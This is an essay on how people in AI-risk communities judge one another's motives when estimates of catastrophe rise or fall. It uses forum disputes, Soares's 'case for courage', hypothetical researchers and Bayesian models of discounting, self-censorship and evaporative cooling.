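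In another discussion, an opponent told Violet Hour that any one of a vast array of things could cause doom. Violet Hour answered that the opponent had to show, for each of them, that failure there would probably bring catastrophe even if everything else went well. One version of the argument names three conditions, any of which would supposedly be enough for humanity to be dead by 2070: fewer than 20 years to prepare for AGI, a technical problem that isn't fairly easy, and a research culture that doesn't deal competently with alignment. To establish the first, its defenders must explain why having so little time would probably lead to extinction even if the problem were easy and competent people were working on it. Violet Hour was not persuaded that it would.

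Suppose each of the three conditions has a 50% chance of holding, independently of the others. If any one of them is enough for catastrophe, the probability is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If catastrophe requires all three, it is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The list of conditions doesn't show which calculation is correct, so someone will find the first more natural if they already expect doom and the second if they expect survival.

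Ben's colleague could test whether Ben's arguments support his estimate by checking whether the estimate changes when one of them fails. If Ben relied on the five routes with a 5% chance each and then accepted that one was impossible, his estimate should fall from about 23% to about 19%. If he abandoned three of the routes, found no new evidence and still said 23%, his colleague could fairly conclude that he had some other reason for the number.

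Barnett and colleagues make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, who did not foresee today's language models or predict that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly. Barnett and colleagues write that whenever new evidence has seemed to challenge the two men's theory, they have maintained that it was compatible with the theory all along. This criticism of the theory would stand even if both men were disinterested, but it is weaker as evidence of a motive. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the decisive test comes only when an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that good behaviour before then reveals little. People who sincerely believed this wouldn't lower their estimates much because current chatbots behave well. An unchanged estimate suggests a motive only when the person's own argument implies that it should have changed.

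### Reversing the accusation

In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one participant raised a more general objection to the claim that safety workers exaggerate for money and status. The participant argued that the claim was easy to reverse, since AI developers who play the risk down protect their profits and are admired for their technology rather than feared. One could also say the same of people who work on nuclear war or climate change. The participant accepted that motivated reasoning might explain part of the gap between superforecasters and experts, but wanted further evidence before believing it.

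Selection effects can also bias estimates in either direction. A participant in the same discussion granted that perhaps only people with a p(doom) above 1% bother to become AI safety researchers. But forecasters who put it above 1% may already have left for AI safety, making the remaining forecasters' estimates too low.

Even a single company's interests can explain opposite statements. Yampolskiy suspects AI companies of denying the danger to protect their business, while others suspect their executives of exaggerating it to attract investors. Anyone who accepts both explanations can attribute whatever an executive says to money, and will learn nothing about the risk from doing so. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concedes that these incentives are weak evidence of how far to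 trust the executives, but objects to dismissing the danger on that basis without looking at the arguments.

The same dispute arose on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, after someone posted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Nick Laing found the arguments reasonable but had trouble reading them in good faith, because the founders of Mechanize make their living by speeding up AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that this logic "cuts both ways". Bouchard said that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that they would probably lose that money if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low.

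Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, thought the incentives toward alarm and toward optimism were far from equally strong. He wrote that an OpenAI researcher working on preparing for dangerous capabilities would start on $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares, so neither salary was large by the industry's standards. But Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Kwa also doubted that donors would abandon Yudkowsky if he grew more hopeful and turned to some finer problem in alignment. A participant called David T replied that alarm was plainly profitable for Yudkowsky, though he didn't think profit was the motive, and that only people with a good chance of a comparable job at an AI company gave up money by working for MIRI. He thought the larger financial reward was for having strong views of any kind about AI, compared with strong views about malaria or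 factory farming. If he is right, people have a financial reason to think AI is important, whether their p(doom) is high or low.

Barnett said money was very unlikely to have influenced Yudkowsky much. He conceded that the charge was more plausible in his own case, since he stood to profit far more. But he had been arguing against AI risk in hundreds of posts and conversations since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. He thought people's views depended much more on those around them than on money, and cited the many billionaires who support higher taxes.

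The order of events is better evidence than the size of a salary, because a payment can't have caused a belief that came before it. By Bouchard's account, Yudkowsky's main views date from around 2005, so he can make the same defence. But it covers only how a belief began, and money or friends may still keep someone from abandoning it later. Barnett also argued that he could have made more money by staying silent or by founding a company with a reputation for safety. Another participant, Nick K., thought this addressed deliberate deception rather than motivated reasoning, since people may give up a lot to keep a coherent story about themselves. The same is true of pessimists who gave up well-paid work because of their fears. Their sacrifice is good evidence that they are sincere, but it may also make the belief harder to drop.

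A donor might try to remove the financial motive. Michael Dickens recalled a donation meant to make Yudkowsky rich enough to declare AI risk unimportant and close MIRI without hardship. Dickens first thought this donation was the source of the $600,000 salary, then corrected himself. A gift like this could free someone from needing the job, but they would still have to tell their friends and readers that they had been wrong for twenty years.

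Bouchard could not know whether money had biased either side and was willing to give both the benefit of the doubt. A commenter in Leong's discussion of Mechanize also could not know whether money had distorted the founders' judgment, but called the affair "certainly suspicious". Another worried that optimists could easily find financial opportunities that depended on their staying optimistic. Trust and suspicion are both defensible when nobody can know another person's motives, but the colleague should apply the same one to Ana and Ben.

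### What a motive does to testimony

Suppose Ben's colleague somehow established that a particular safety researcher was biased towards alarm. Likelihood ratios could help her decide how much weight to give the researcher's opinion. An unbiased researcher might call the risk high 90% of the time when it was high and 30% of the time when it was low. Hearing that unbiased researcher call the risk high would multiply the colleague's odds that it was high by 0.90/0.30, or three. If loyalty and career led the biased researcher to call the risk high 90% of the time in both cases, the likelihood ratio would be one, and the colleague should keep the odds she had before.

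Someone who discounts a biased alarm has no reason to put the risk below her estimate before she heard it, because a biased alarm is not evidence of safety. Likewise, if an executive would call a product safe whatever the facts, the assurance is not evidence of safety or danger. Critics who show that pessimists have motives can thus justify giving less weight to the pessimists' opinions, but they need evidence about AI to show that the risk is low.

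The researcher's published experiments differ from her opinion because other people can rerun them without knowing why she did them. A motive is still a reason to ask which experiments she left out. So Ben should expect the same questions about his reading that his colleague could fairly ask Ana.

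## Whether social pressure favours alarm or understatement

Ana and Ben both announced their new estimates, so the argument has been about how their colleague responded. Some people in the field think a larger distortion happens earlier, when researchers decide whether to announce an estimate at all. Suppose a third member of the team, Cara, has a p(doom) of 70%. A senator's adviser asks what worries her about AI. Cara is afraid of sounding like a crank, so she talks about terrorists using chatbots to design a virus, and the adviser leaves believing experts fear this most.

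If many researchers behave like Cara, outsiders hear lower estimates than researchers hold. Each person who holds back can also make an estimate of 70% rarer in public and more embarrassing for the next person to state. People who take this view can accept that Ana's colleague treated her unfairly, but they think one awkward question at work matters little compared with the pressure on Cara, whose listeners have the power to do something about the danger.

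The two pressures also have different effects. Cara still believes 70%, and only her listeners are misled. Suspicion might make Ana keep quiet too, but it might also make her read the next reassuring experiment less generously, which would change her own estimate. A community could have both problems, with members who are too gloomy in private and too reassuring in public.

### Soares's case for courage

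Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) is a plea to people in Cara's position, written a few months before he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accuses many people who understand the danger, especially in Washington, of being too cowardly when they talk about it. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. But the official was already worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

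Soares's main evidence is the praise the book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people they could reach only through distant acquaintances, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also endorsed it. But famous people seldom answered unsolicited emails, and most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. He admits that his table of these attempts "quickly devolved into chaos".

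The LessWrong moderator who selected the post for promotion found the argument only moderately convincing, because it depended so much on how Soares had gathered the endorsements. The moderator also regretted sometimes being too cautious about stating views on AI, and partly blamed advice to be careful. This is a first-hand account of the pressure Soares describes, but it comes from one person.

The endorsements also suggest that the pressure is weaker than Cara thinks. If generals and economists respond well to blunt talk of extinction, she would suffer less for it than she fears. Soares similarly suspects that people mistake their own discomfort about saying something radical for knowledge that listeners would react badly. He attributes much of the understatement to the expectation of punishment, and he has found fewer people who want to punish anyone than he expected.

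Soares draws a similar lesson from SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised friends who were helping to draft it to say much more explicitly that AI threatened human extinction. They did not. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of the friends concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had not been frank enough. He argues that neither Senator Ted Cruz nor J. D. Vance had understood that anyone was worried about extinction, since Cruz spoke of AI regulation as an obstacle in the race with China and Vance as a gift to established companies. He also thinks people find it suspicious when someone who expects everybody to die asks for annual reports.

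Soares concedes that he and his friend could each explain the bill's failure by what they already believed, so it didn't support either view. A commenter called Buck thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, aimed squarely at extinction. He recalled expecting such a bill to be less likely to pass but better for public discussion, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. His friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept, but wasn't sure that a franker bill would have done better in 2023.

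A former worker at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, offered some evidence for Soares's view. The campaigner had hoped to recruit people through other complaints about AI and persuade them about the risk of extinction later. PauseAI got the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art to share its material, but nobody took it up. Its campaigns on copyright also drew little attention. This suggests that Cara's milder subject may gain her nothing, though it doesn't show that talk of extinction recruits more people.

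### What Soares is praising

Soares asks people to state plainly a belief they already hold, and he does not praise anyone for raising an estimate. His test is whether speakers have named what they take to be the main problem, not how much they have alarmed their listeners. A warning about bioweapons is therefore cowardly from Cara, who is really afraid of superintelligence, but frank from a colleague who thinks bioweapons are the greater danger.

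This advice applies to Ana as much as to Cara. If Ana now puts the risk at 15%, being courageous means saying so to colleagues who would prefer a higher number. One commenter who disagrees with Soares about much else made nearly this point, writing that people should find the position they do have courage in and speak from there. The commenter doesn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and suggested saying instead, without embarrassment, that there is a real threat to humanity's existence and that society should do more about it.

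However, nearly all of Soares's examples of courage involve saying something alarming, so his readers could easily conclude that courage means giving a high estimate. He adds that someone who gives disaster a fairly low probability only because they expect humanity to change course should still say that the present course leads to disaster. That wouldn't apply to Ana, whose estimate fell because safety training held up.

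The early wording of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* made the confusion worse. Soares recommended sharing concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible", a phrase preserved in an audio reading credited to So8res, his LessWrong username. Buck objected that people dislike hearing a contentious claim treated as obvious, since they wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. He preferred to state the concern plainly while making clear that the listener might not share it. Soares said he had never meant that anyone should pretend to find something obvious, and he changed the sentence.

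Commenters also disagreed about how to recognise understatement. Soares thinks people who have spent years arguing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% come to see themselves as uncertain, so when an official asks how bad things look, they answer vaguely and forget to mention that they consider the whole race reckless. Buck knew nobody who spoke timidly to officials for this reason. A third participant, arguing from the 25% end, had a different reason for not simply saying that the race should stop. This participant thought a movement to stop AI would make things much worse in many possible futures, and couldn't honestly support one without knowing what it would do. The participant drew a comparison with leftists in Iran who argued confidently that the Shah's regime should end, and then saw what replaced it.

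So people who speak cautiously aren't always hiding fear. Soares would need to know what a speaker believed before calling the statement cowardly, just as Ana's colleague would need to know how she had interpreted her experiments before calling her revision wishful. The participant did accept that people with such reservations often don't mention the important point that they would stop the race if they could do so safely, and admitted to having left it out too.

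### Bensinger on equal scrutiny

Pressure against alarm may also come from inside the community. Rob Bensinger, the MIRI colleague who asked for equal scrutiny of optimists and pessimists, thought he saw some in 2022. He was explaining Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" to a puzzled reader, who had mentioned the confusion and concern that Yudkowsky's recent statements were causing. Bensinger took this as a call to hold high estimates of risk to a stricter standard. He was wary of any norm that would make people censor themselves because their views were worrying.

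The reader denied proposing such a standard. The complaint was that Yudkowsky had announced a very extreme probability of doom without explaining his reasoning or what had changed his mind. The same complaint would apply to Ana if she announced 15% and refused to name the experiments. It is about the argument, or the lack of one, rather than either man's motives. The exchange therefore isn't good evidence of a double standard against pessimists, although Bensinger's principle would protect Ana and Cara equally.

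Bensinger also reported that five MIRI researchers had answered a survey of his about a year earlier and put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He was correcting the idea that everyone there gave humanity less than a 5% chance. Even at an institute known for pessimism, three of the five respondents were willing to give figures far below Yudkowsky's. Bensinger couldn't say whether the researchers who didn't answer were gloomier or more hopeful.

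Yudkowsky's post also divided its readers. One complained that seeing it "so strongly upvoted" felt like going crazy, and didn't want such writing on LessWrong. Another had decided to start working on alignment, partly because of the post. The votes suggest that many readers on that forum rewarded an extremely high estimate, or at least Yudkowsky's candour in stating it, though votes can't show which.

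### How people received lower estimates

Soares's more hopeful period is one of the few described cases of a leading pessimist lowering his estimate of the risk. According to a paraphrase of his views in 2014, he saw only a 5% chance of programming adequate safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after the Puerto Rico conference, then later less hopeful. Bensinger's account gives reasons for both changes that an outsider could examine. It doesn't mention anyone suspecting Soares of wishful thinking after the first change or praising his honesty after the second.

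This counts a little against the claim that such communities can't tolerate good news. But Bensinger was defending MIRI against the charge that it refused to become more hopeful. He told the story years later, in a few lines, and didn't report what colleagues said to Soares at the time. Colleagues may also respond more politely to a leader of the institute than to a junior researcher like Ana.

The late-2023 dispute over the "AI optimists" label is better documented. When Belrose wrote of the "Optimist community" on LessWrong, a participant asked her not to invent tribes. The participant feared that the labels would create the division they were meant to describe, and said that most people who had thought hard about advanced AI didn't see themselves as part of an optimistic or a pessimistic camp. Someone else also disliked the label but accused the participant of "playing dumb", saying that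 the rationalist and effective altruist communities were plainly pessimistic and that the new name was a reaction to that.

The participant replied by listing researchers and writers whom those communities respected. In 2019 Rohin Shah reported a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. Paul Christiano put the total risk at around 10–20% in 2022, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave an estimate of about 33% in 2023. The participant added that some of Belrose and Pope's arguments had made acquaintances somewhat more optimistic.

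This is useful evidence that people could hold moderate estimates and remain respected. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people revise their estimates, since those three may have held moderate views all along, and the acquaintances who changed their minds are anonymous. We don't know whether those acquaintances told their colleagues or only a sympathetic friend.

The critics in that exchange objected to the name of Belrose's group, but none of them claimed that she was avoiding an unpleasant truth. One person welcomed a possible debate between her and Soares. The sharpest remark about anyone's sincerity, the accusation of playing dumb, was aimed at the person who had objected to the label. Another commenter pointed out that people admire hopefulness, so a group that calls itself optimistic seems to claim a moral advantage as well as a low p(doom), which was bound to cause resentment.

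Responses to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum were more mixed. One commenter answered the essay's demand for empirical evidence by saying that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated opponents who would accept only one kind of evidence. Another argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical because the dangerous behaviour may not appear in advance. Both addressed the essay's argument, whereas Nick Laing was uneasy about the motives of founders who profit from faster AI. He might have trusted the same essay from someone with no company, so his reaction doesn't show that a low estimate is enough to make people suspicious of whoever holds it.

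Some people who favour faster development have attributed motives to their opponents in return. In another argument on that forum, about a new AI company, one participant wrote that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value and that people reacted to dissent as a cult would. A critic called this lazy, since anyone who disagrees with a group can call it a cult. The critic was right that the word explains nothing by itself, and people can be dogmatic about slowing AI and still have good reasons for wanting to.

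### Diagnosing the frightened

The longest attempts on LessWrong to attribute motives have been directed at pessimists. Valentine, who joined the rationalist community in 2011, published one in 2022. He wrote that people terrified of the apocalypse were under an illusion, and that they were using the fear of AI to distract themselves from some older pain they couldn't bear to face. He said the distraction became a habit, as drinking does for an alcoholic, and invited readers to get sober. He said AI risk was real, but that dealing with it was not what LessWrong was actually about.

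One reader said the description had a lot in common with how they used to operate and that the advice would have helped them, though they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another described friends who tried to outdo one another in worry, as if greater fear proved that someone was cleverer and better at spotting threats. If that description is accurate, a member of that circle could gain standing by raising an estimate and lose it by lowering one, which is the pressure towards alarm that Ana might complain of.

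Others said Valentine's account did not describe them. One reported nothing like the inner experience he described and still believed that AGI was likely to wipe out humanity. Another would have welcomed the post if it had said only that some people's terror comes from pain unrelated to AI, and had offered ways to tell whether one's own does. A third called it a "fully general counterargument", because Valentine could attribute any disagreement to the addiction. These are strong objections, and Ana could make the third to a colleague who treated her denial of wishful thinking as further proof of it.

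Valentine tried again in mid-2025 with a more cautious post. He proposed that if the situation still felt basically the same in 2028, the community should pause and reconsider its focus on doom. He speculated that many very intelligent people might be carrying distress from before they could talk and expressing it by describing the world as horrifying. Several commenters replied that 2028 was too early, since most forecasts of advanced AI allowed for a later arrival. But one found the post much more reasonable than his earlier one and thought Valentine had taken the criticism of it seriously.

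The speculation about infancy persuaded fewer people. One commenter compared it to Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why an opponent is wrong without first showing that they are. Another doubted that accomplished researchers had a childhood trauma that clouded their judgment about AI but not about subjects where their results could be checked. Valentine replied that he thought it very unlikely that AI risk was all projection. He claimed that strong psychological influences make it harder to tell what is real, and that the usual arguments for doom don't account for this.

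One participant went further than Valentine and called pessimism a coping mechanism. Believing the world is about to end makes paying the bills or washing the dishes seem trivial, which gives people an excuse not to do it. Ana's colleague suspected her of coping when she lowered her estimate. By this reasoning Ben was coping when he raised his, but neither suspicion bears on the experiments they read.

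These posts are evidence against the strongest version of the complaint about unequal suspicion, that people question motives only when a conclusion is comforting. Valentine questioned the motives of frightened people at length, on their own forum, and found some support. His critics may have been objecting to bad psychology, or they may have been protecting a belief that held the group together. It would help to check whether they object as strongly when someone attributes an optimist's views to wishful thinking.

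### Forums, laboratories and legislatures

Social pressure probably favours alarm with some audiences and understatement with others. In a hypothetical team of ten, five people have a p(doom) of 70% and five have one of 10%, for an average of 40%. In a meeting with a senator, three of the pessimists keep quiet for fear of seeming extreme, so the senator hears an average of about 27%. On a forum, three of the optimists keep quiet for fear of seeming naive, and readers see an average of about 53%. Although no one's estimate has changed, the senator and the readers would disagree about whether the team understates the danger, even if both accurately recorded what they were told.

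The case that social pressure favours understatement is strongest in legislatures. Soares says some members of Congress praised the book privately but none would endorse it publicly, which suggests that politicians feel the pressure themselves. That pressure may be easing, as Soares has found officials unexpectedly receptive since 2023. He gives much of the credit to people who spoke frankly to them, while Buck thinks officials became more receptive almost entirely because AI systems became more capable. If Buck is right, Cara would have had less success speaking just as frankly a few years earlier.

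Much less is known about laboratories. Buck thought the fact that many safety researchers work at AI companies was a much bigger obstacle to conveying how reckless the situation is than disagreement over percentages. Most people in AI whom Soares and Yudkowsky contacted declined to comment on the book, perhaps because their employers would have disliked them doing so. But some may have declined because they disagreed with the book's call for a halt, and their refusals don't show how large they thought the risk was. In 2026 a LessWrong critic accused Anthropic of playing down the danger by presenting itself as a normal company that talks about safety and responsibility, and thought the messages from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, were often worse. The critic offered no record of what the company's staff privately believed.

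Laboratory employees can face the opposite pressure when they post on forums. In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Geoffrey Miller argued that people with real courage would call those who build AGI evil and ostracise them. He thought high salaries led AGI developers to ignore their moral doubts. When the discussion turned to comparisons with the Nazis, Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that he took the risk very seriously and that such comparisons made him less willing to talk to the people making them. Others defended the moral judgment but refused to call most laboratory staff evil. A colleague of Barak's with a p(doom) of 5% might read that exchange and decide not to share the estimate there.

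LessWrong seems to contain pressure in both directions. Its users have given high votes both to very gloomy posts and to criticisms of them. One participant in Soares's comment section recalled that Quintin Pope had put his p(doom) at around 1% before leaving the site. Another user, discouraged by how much seemed wrong in the site's AI discussions, was considering staying away. People with unwelcome views can leave without anyone accusing them of anything, and those who remain will then seem to agree more than the original members did.

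### Why anecdotes cannot give a rate

These cases don't show how often people question the motives behind each kind of revision. Suppose that in one year forum members announce 200 upward revisions and 40 downward ones, and that people question the motives behind 20 of the upward revisions and 8 of the downward ones. Somebody collecting examples would find more than twice as many challenges to upward revisions, even though only 10% of upward revisions were challenged, compared with 20% of downward ones. To calculate these rates, the collector would also need to count the unchallenged revisions, which are much less memorable.

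Severe pressure may also produce few anecdotes. If Ana is sure that her colleagues will question her motives, she won't announce her revision, and there will be no unfair reply to quote. Similarly, Cara's conversation with the adviser went smoothly because she never mentioned her 70%. A small number of recorded attacks could mean that people are tolerant or that they have learned to keep quiet.

Participants' general impressions don't settle the question. In the discussion of Valentine's 2025 post, one person thought there was already too much talk about psychology, while Valentine said he heard almost nothing but arguments about AI itself. Another commenter, who had first mocked the post and then felt sorry for Valentine, remembered many discussions in which people with a high p(doom) had been rude and had vilified AI researchers. The commenter searched for them and found one comment, which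 "wasn't that bad", and the replies to Valentine's earlier post. The missing discussions may well have happened, but a search that starts from memory can't establish how common they were. Finding out whether the direction of a revision alone changes the response would take a controlled comparison of similar revisions.

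## How unequal discounting moves a group's estimate

Suppose a controlled comparison found that Ana's team gives reassuring evidence less weight than it deserves. The effect on the team's estimate could be trivial or enormous, depending on the size of the discount and on the strength and amount of the evidence. A simple model with hypothetical numbers can show how these factors affect a group's estimate, though not whether any real group behaves this way.

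### One group, one discount

Imagine that the team keeps a single shared p(doom) and updates it in log odds. It counts every alarming item in full. It multiplies every reassuring item by a discount weight w, the fraction of its proper force that the team gives it. A weight of 1 means equal treatment, and a weight of 0 means ignoring good news altogether. If every item changes the odds by the same factor r, upwards or downwards, then after A alarming items and B reassuring ones

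new log odds = old log odds + (A − wB) × ln r.

The team starts with a p(doom) of 10%, or odds of 0.111. It reads ten alarming papers that each multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.5 and ten reassuring papers that each divide them by 1.5. If it weights the papers equally, they cancel out and its estimate stays at 10%. If it gives the reassuring papers a weight w of 0.5, those ten count as only five. The five alarming papers that aren't offset multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. This raises the odds to 0.844, a p(doom) of about 46%.

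This upward drift comes from how a group treats evidence, not from the evidence itself. The team might never notice it, because anyone could attribute the effect of a single paper to healthy caution. After one reassuring paper, a fair reader's estimate would fall from 10% to 6.9%, and the team's would fall to 8.3%.

Published models of individual belief also allow for unequal reactions to good and bad news. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) gives the two separate weights and calls it a "bad news effect" when bad news has the larger weight. *Conservative Updating* (2021) allows for people who react more strongly to bad news.

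People might discount good news even without suspecting anyone's motives. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025), a study of how stock prices respond to news, describes Epstein and Schneider's theory that investors who can't tell how reliable their information is, and dislike not knowing, treat bad news as highly informative and good news as imprecise. Suppose Ana's team thinks each experiment could change the odds by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. If it prepares for the worst by counting alarming results at 2 and reassuring ones at 1.2, it gives the reassuring ones about a quarter as much weight as the alarming ones. That may be a sensible way to choose precautions, but it doesn't produce the team's best estimate of the danger.

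A discount on reassurance also differs from confirmation bias, in which people discount whatever contradicts their present view. *Dynamics of Public Opinion Evolution with Asymmetric Cognitive Bias* (2021) models confirmation bias separately from a bias towards negative opinions. A team that began at 10% and gave half weight to evidence against its low estimate would discount the alarming papers and finish at about 1.4%, instead of the 46% it would reach by discounting the reassuring ones. One could tell which bias a group has by watching how its members treat alarming results while their estimate is still low.

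### When the discount leads away from the truth

The example with ten papers on each side was a convenient special case. Usually the evidence should favour the truth, at least slightly, and a discount may or may not be large enough to overcome that advantage.

Suppose each item points the right way with probability q. An alarming item then appears with probability q if the danger is real and 1 − q if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is r = q/(1 − q). For example, items that are right 60% of the time have a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the danger is not real, a fraction q of the items will be reassuring and 1 − q alarming, and the average change in the team's log odds per item is

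(1 − q) × ln r − w × q × ln r.

This is positive whenever w is less than (1 − q)/q, or 1/r, and the team then becomes more and more afraid of a danger that doesn't exist.

For r = 1.5 the threshold is 0.67, so a discount weight of 0.5 is too low. Of 20 items, about 8 will be alarming and 12 reassuring. A fair team that started at 10% would fall to about 2%, but the discounting team would rise to 20%. After 200 items in the same proportions it would be at 99.7%, so more evidence makes its mistake worse. With a weight of 0.8, the team would reach the right answer, but more slowly than it should.

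Weak evidence makes even small discounts harmful. For r = 1.1 the threshold is 0.91, because items this weak are right only about 52% of the time. If there is no danger, reassuring items barely outnumber alarming ones, and discounting them by a fifth is enough to reverse the balance. After 1,000 such items, a team that gives reassuring evidence a weight of 0.8 would raise its estimate of the danger from 10% to about 96%. Much of the evidence about AI catastrophe may be this weak, since experiments on existing systems bear only indirectly on systems that nobody has built.

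A team that weights optimistic evidence below the threshold will eventually be nearly certain of catastrophe whether or not one is coming, so an outsider learns nothing from its certainty. If the danger is real, a discounting team does reach the right answer sooner than a fair one, which a defender of the discount might count in its favour.

The economists Bohren and Hauser (2021) published the closest counterpart to this model in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*. In their model, people act one after another, each trying to work out which of two states of the world is true. Everyone has a private signal, most also see what earlier people did, and all of them read every signal as stronger evidence for one particular state than it really is. Bohren and Hauser look at the average change in people's log odds, weighted by how often each action really occurs, as in the calculation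 above. If the favoured state is false, people with a mild slant still learn the truth, but those with a severe slant become certain of the false state.

With an intermediate slant, beliefs never settle. Once nearly everyone thinks AI is safe, listeners learn little from another reassuring statement, because most people would have made it anyway, while an occasional warning has a large effect. Once nearly everyone is alarmed, the reverse is true. The simple model lacks this cycle because the mix of papers doesn't depend on what the team believes.

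Members can also learn a discount from one another. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) models a population in which people influence both how others interpret evidence and what others believe. It concludes that everyone can become firmly convinced of the same thing even though no one ever has a precise model of the evidence. So if everyone in the team agreed that Ana's experiments counted for little, they might agree only because they had learned from the same few people how to interpret experiments.

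### When reassurance deserves less weight

Defenders of the suspicion would object that the model assumes reassuring reports are as honest as alarming ones. Suppose that half of all reporters say the danger is small whatever they find, and that the rest are honest and right 60% of the time. If the danger is real, the honest half give reassuring reports 40% of the time, so the probability of a reassuring report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.7. If the danger isn't real, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8. A reassuring report therefore multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, whereas one from a reporter known to be honest would multiply them by 0.667. On the log scale, the first report should get about a third of the weight of the second.

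Alarming reports keep their full evidential weight, since only honest reporters give them. The probability of an alarming report is 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't, a ratio of 1.5 as before. In this scenario, it is correct to treat alarming and reassuring reports unequally.

The table shows where a team that started at 10% would end up after 100 reports, if each kind arrived in its average proportion.

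| Reporters | Is the danger real? | Reassurance at full weight | Reassurance at a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always reassure | No | Below 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Half always reassure | Yes | Below 0.1% | 65% |
| All honest | No | Below 0.1% | 99.8% |
| All honest | Yes | 99.7% | Above 99.9% |

Whether a team should discount reassurance depends on who the reporters are. If half of them always reassure and the danger is real, a team that trusts everyone will badly underestimate it. Discounting reassurance leads to an equally large error when everyone is honest and there is no danger, so neither policy is the cautious one in general.

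The calculation also makes a vague suspicion specific. If honest reporters are right 60% of the time, giving reassurance half weight is correct when about a third of all reporters would have reassured people regardless. Ana's colleague can ask herself whether she believes that. She can also check her assumption against the reports. If half the reporters always reassured people, at least 70% of reports would be reassuring on average, even with a real danger. If she assumed half and only 60% of reports are reassuring, she has probably assumed too many. Ana herself estimated 40% before she estimated 15%, so she hasn't always reassured people, though she could have acquired a motive since.

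Two people can disagree sharply about the same reports because they disagree about the reporters. According to *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), earlier papers suggest that people who follow Bayes' rule can move apart on one question only if they are also uncertain about another. That other question could be whether the reporters are honest. If so, the quickest way to settle an argument about doom may be to discuss the reporters' honesty first.

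Motivated pessimists reverse the result. If half of reporters always raise the alarm and the rest are honest, an alarming report multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, so alarming reports, rather than reassuring ones, should get a third of the weight they would get at face value. If a third of reporters always reassure, a third always alarm and a third are honest, both kinds of report should get the same discount. Whether to suspect only Ana therefore depends on how common each motive is. A team that knows which reporters are biased can do better than any general discount by ignoring them and believing the others.

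### Members who leave or fall silent

Departures can raise a group's average even if nobody changes their mind, as with the 100 people who took up AI risk. If five members have estimates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, their average is 30%. If the two lowest leave, the average rises to 40%, and the member at 30%, who was in the middle, is now the lowest. If that member leaves too, the average rises to 45%.

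Suppose the two lowest members stay but stop mentioning their estimates. The visible average is again 40%, and everyone, including the silent pair, moves halfway towards it out of respect for their colleagues' judgment. The five estimates become 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45%, so the average of all five rises from 30% to 35%, whereas the departures alone changed no one's estimate. If all five had spoken and moved halfway towards the average they heard, that average would have stayed at 30%.

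The economist Loury explains in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* why a reasonable person might keep quiet. Listeners judge whether a speaker shares the group's values partly from the opinions the speaker expresses. If people hostile to the group often make a certain argument, a loyal member who makes it risks looking hostile too. Loyal members therefore avoid the argument, so it comes mostly from people who don't care what the group thinks of them, and listeners have even more reason to assume that anyone who makes it is hostile. Loury writes that moderates "hoard" their opinions, as people hoard good coins and spend bad ones. If Ana's team hears low estimates mainly from company spokesmen, a colleague who agrees with her may prefer to say nothing.

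In Loury's account, members stay silent without a censor, and the silence can last even if every member regrets it. *Acceptable Discourse* (Golman, 2021) reaches a related conclusion with a model in which listeners may attribute an unpopular opinion either to bad values or to different beliefs about the facts. The same population can settle into a norm with strong or weak pressure to conform. Golman adds that the norm can change what people privately believe, through motivated reasoning and persuasion. The same pressures could just as well silence members with high estimates, such as Cara.

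### Evaporative cooling

LessWrong users call the effect of departures on a group's beliefs "evaporative cooling". Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, borrowed the term from a technique for cooling a cloud of trapped atoms. The barrier around the trap is just high enough that only unusually fast atoms escape. Each one takes more than its share of energy, so the average energy of the others falls. Yudkowsky suggested that a group under strain loses its most sceptical members first, because they find it easiest to leave. Extreme believers are then left talking with slightly less extreme ones, and the group's new middle lies between them.

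He added that the remaining members might also become more extreme as individuals, because they would encourage one another with no moderates to restrain them. As an example, he recalled a mailing list on which a small group of social democrats insulted every libertarian. Most libertarians left, most of the others stopped posting, and the list moved well to the left. He doubted that anyone had planned it.

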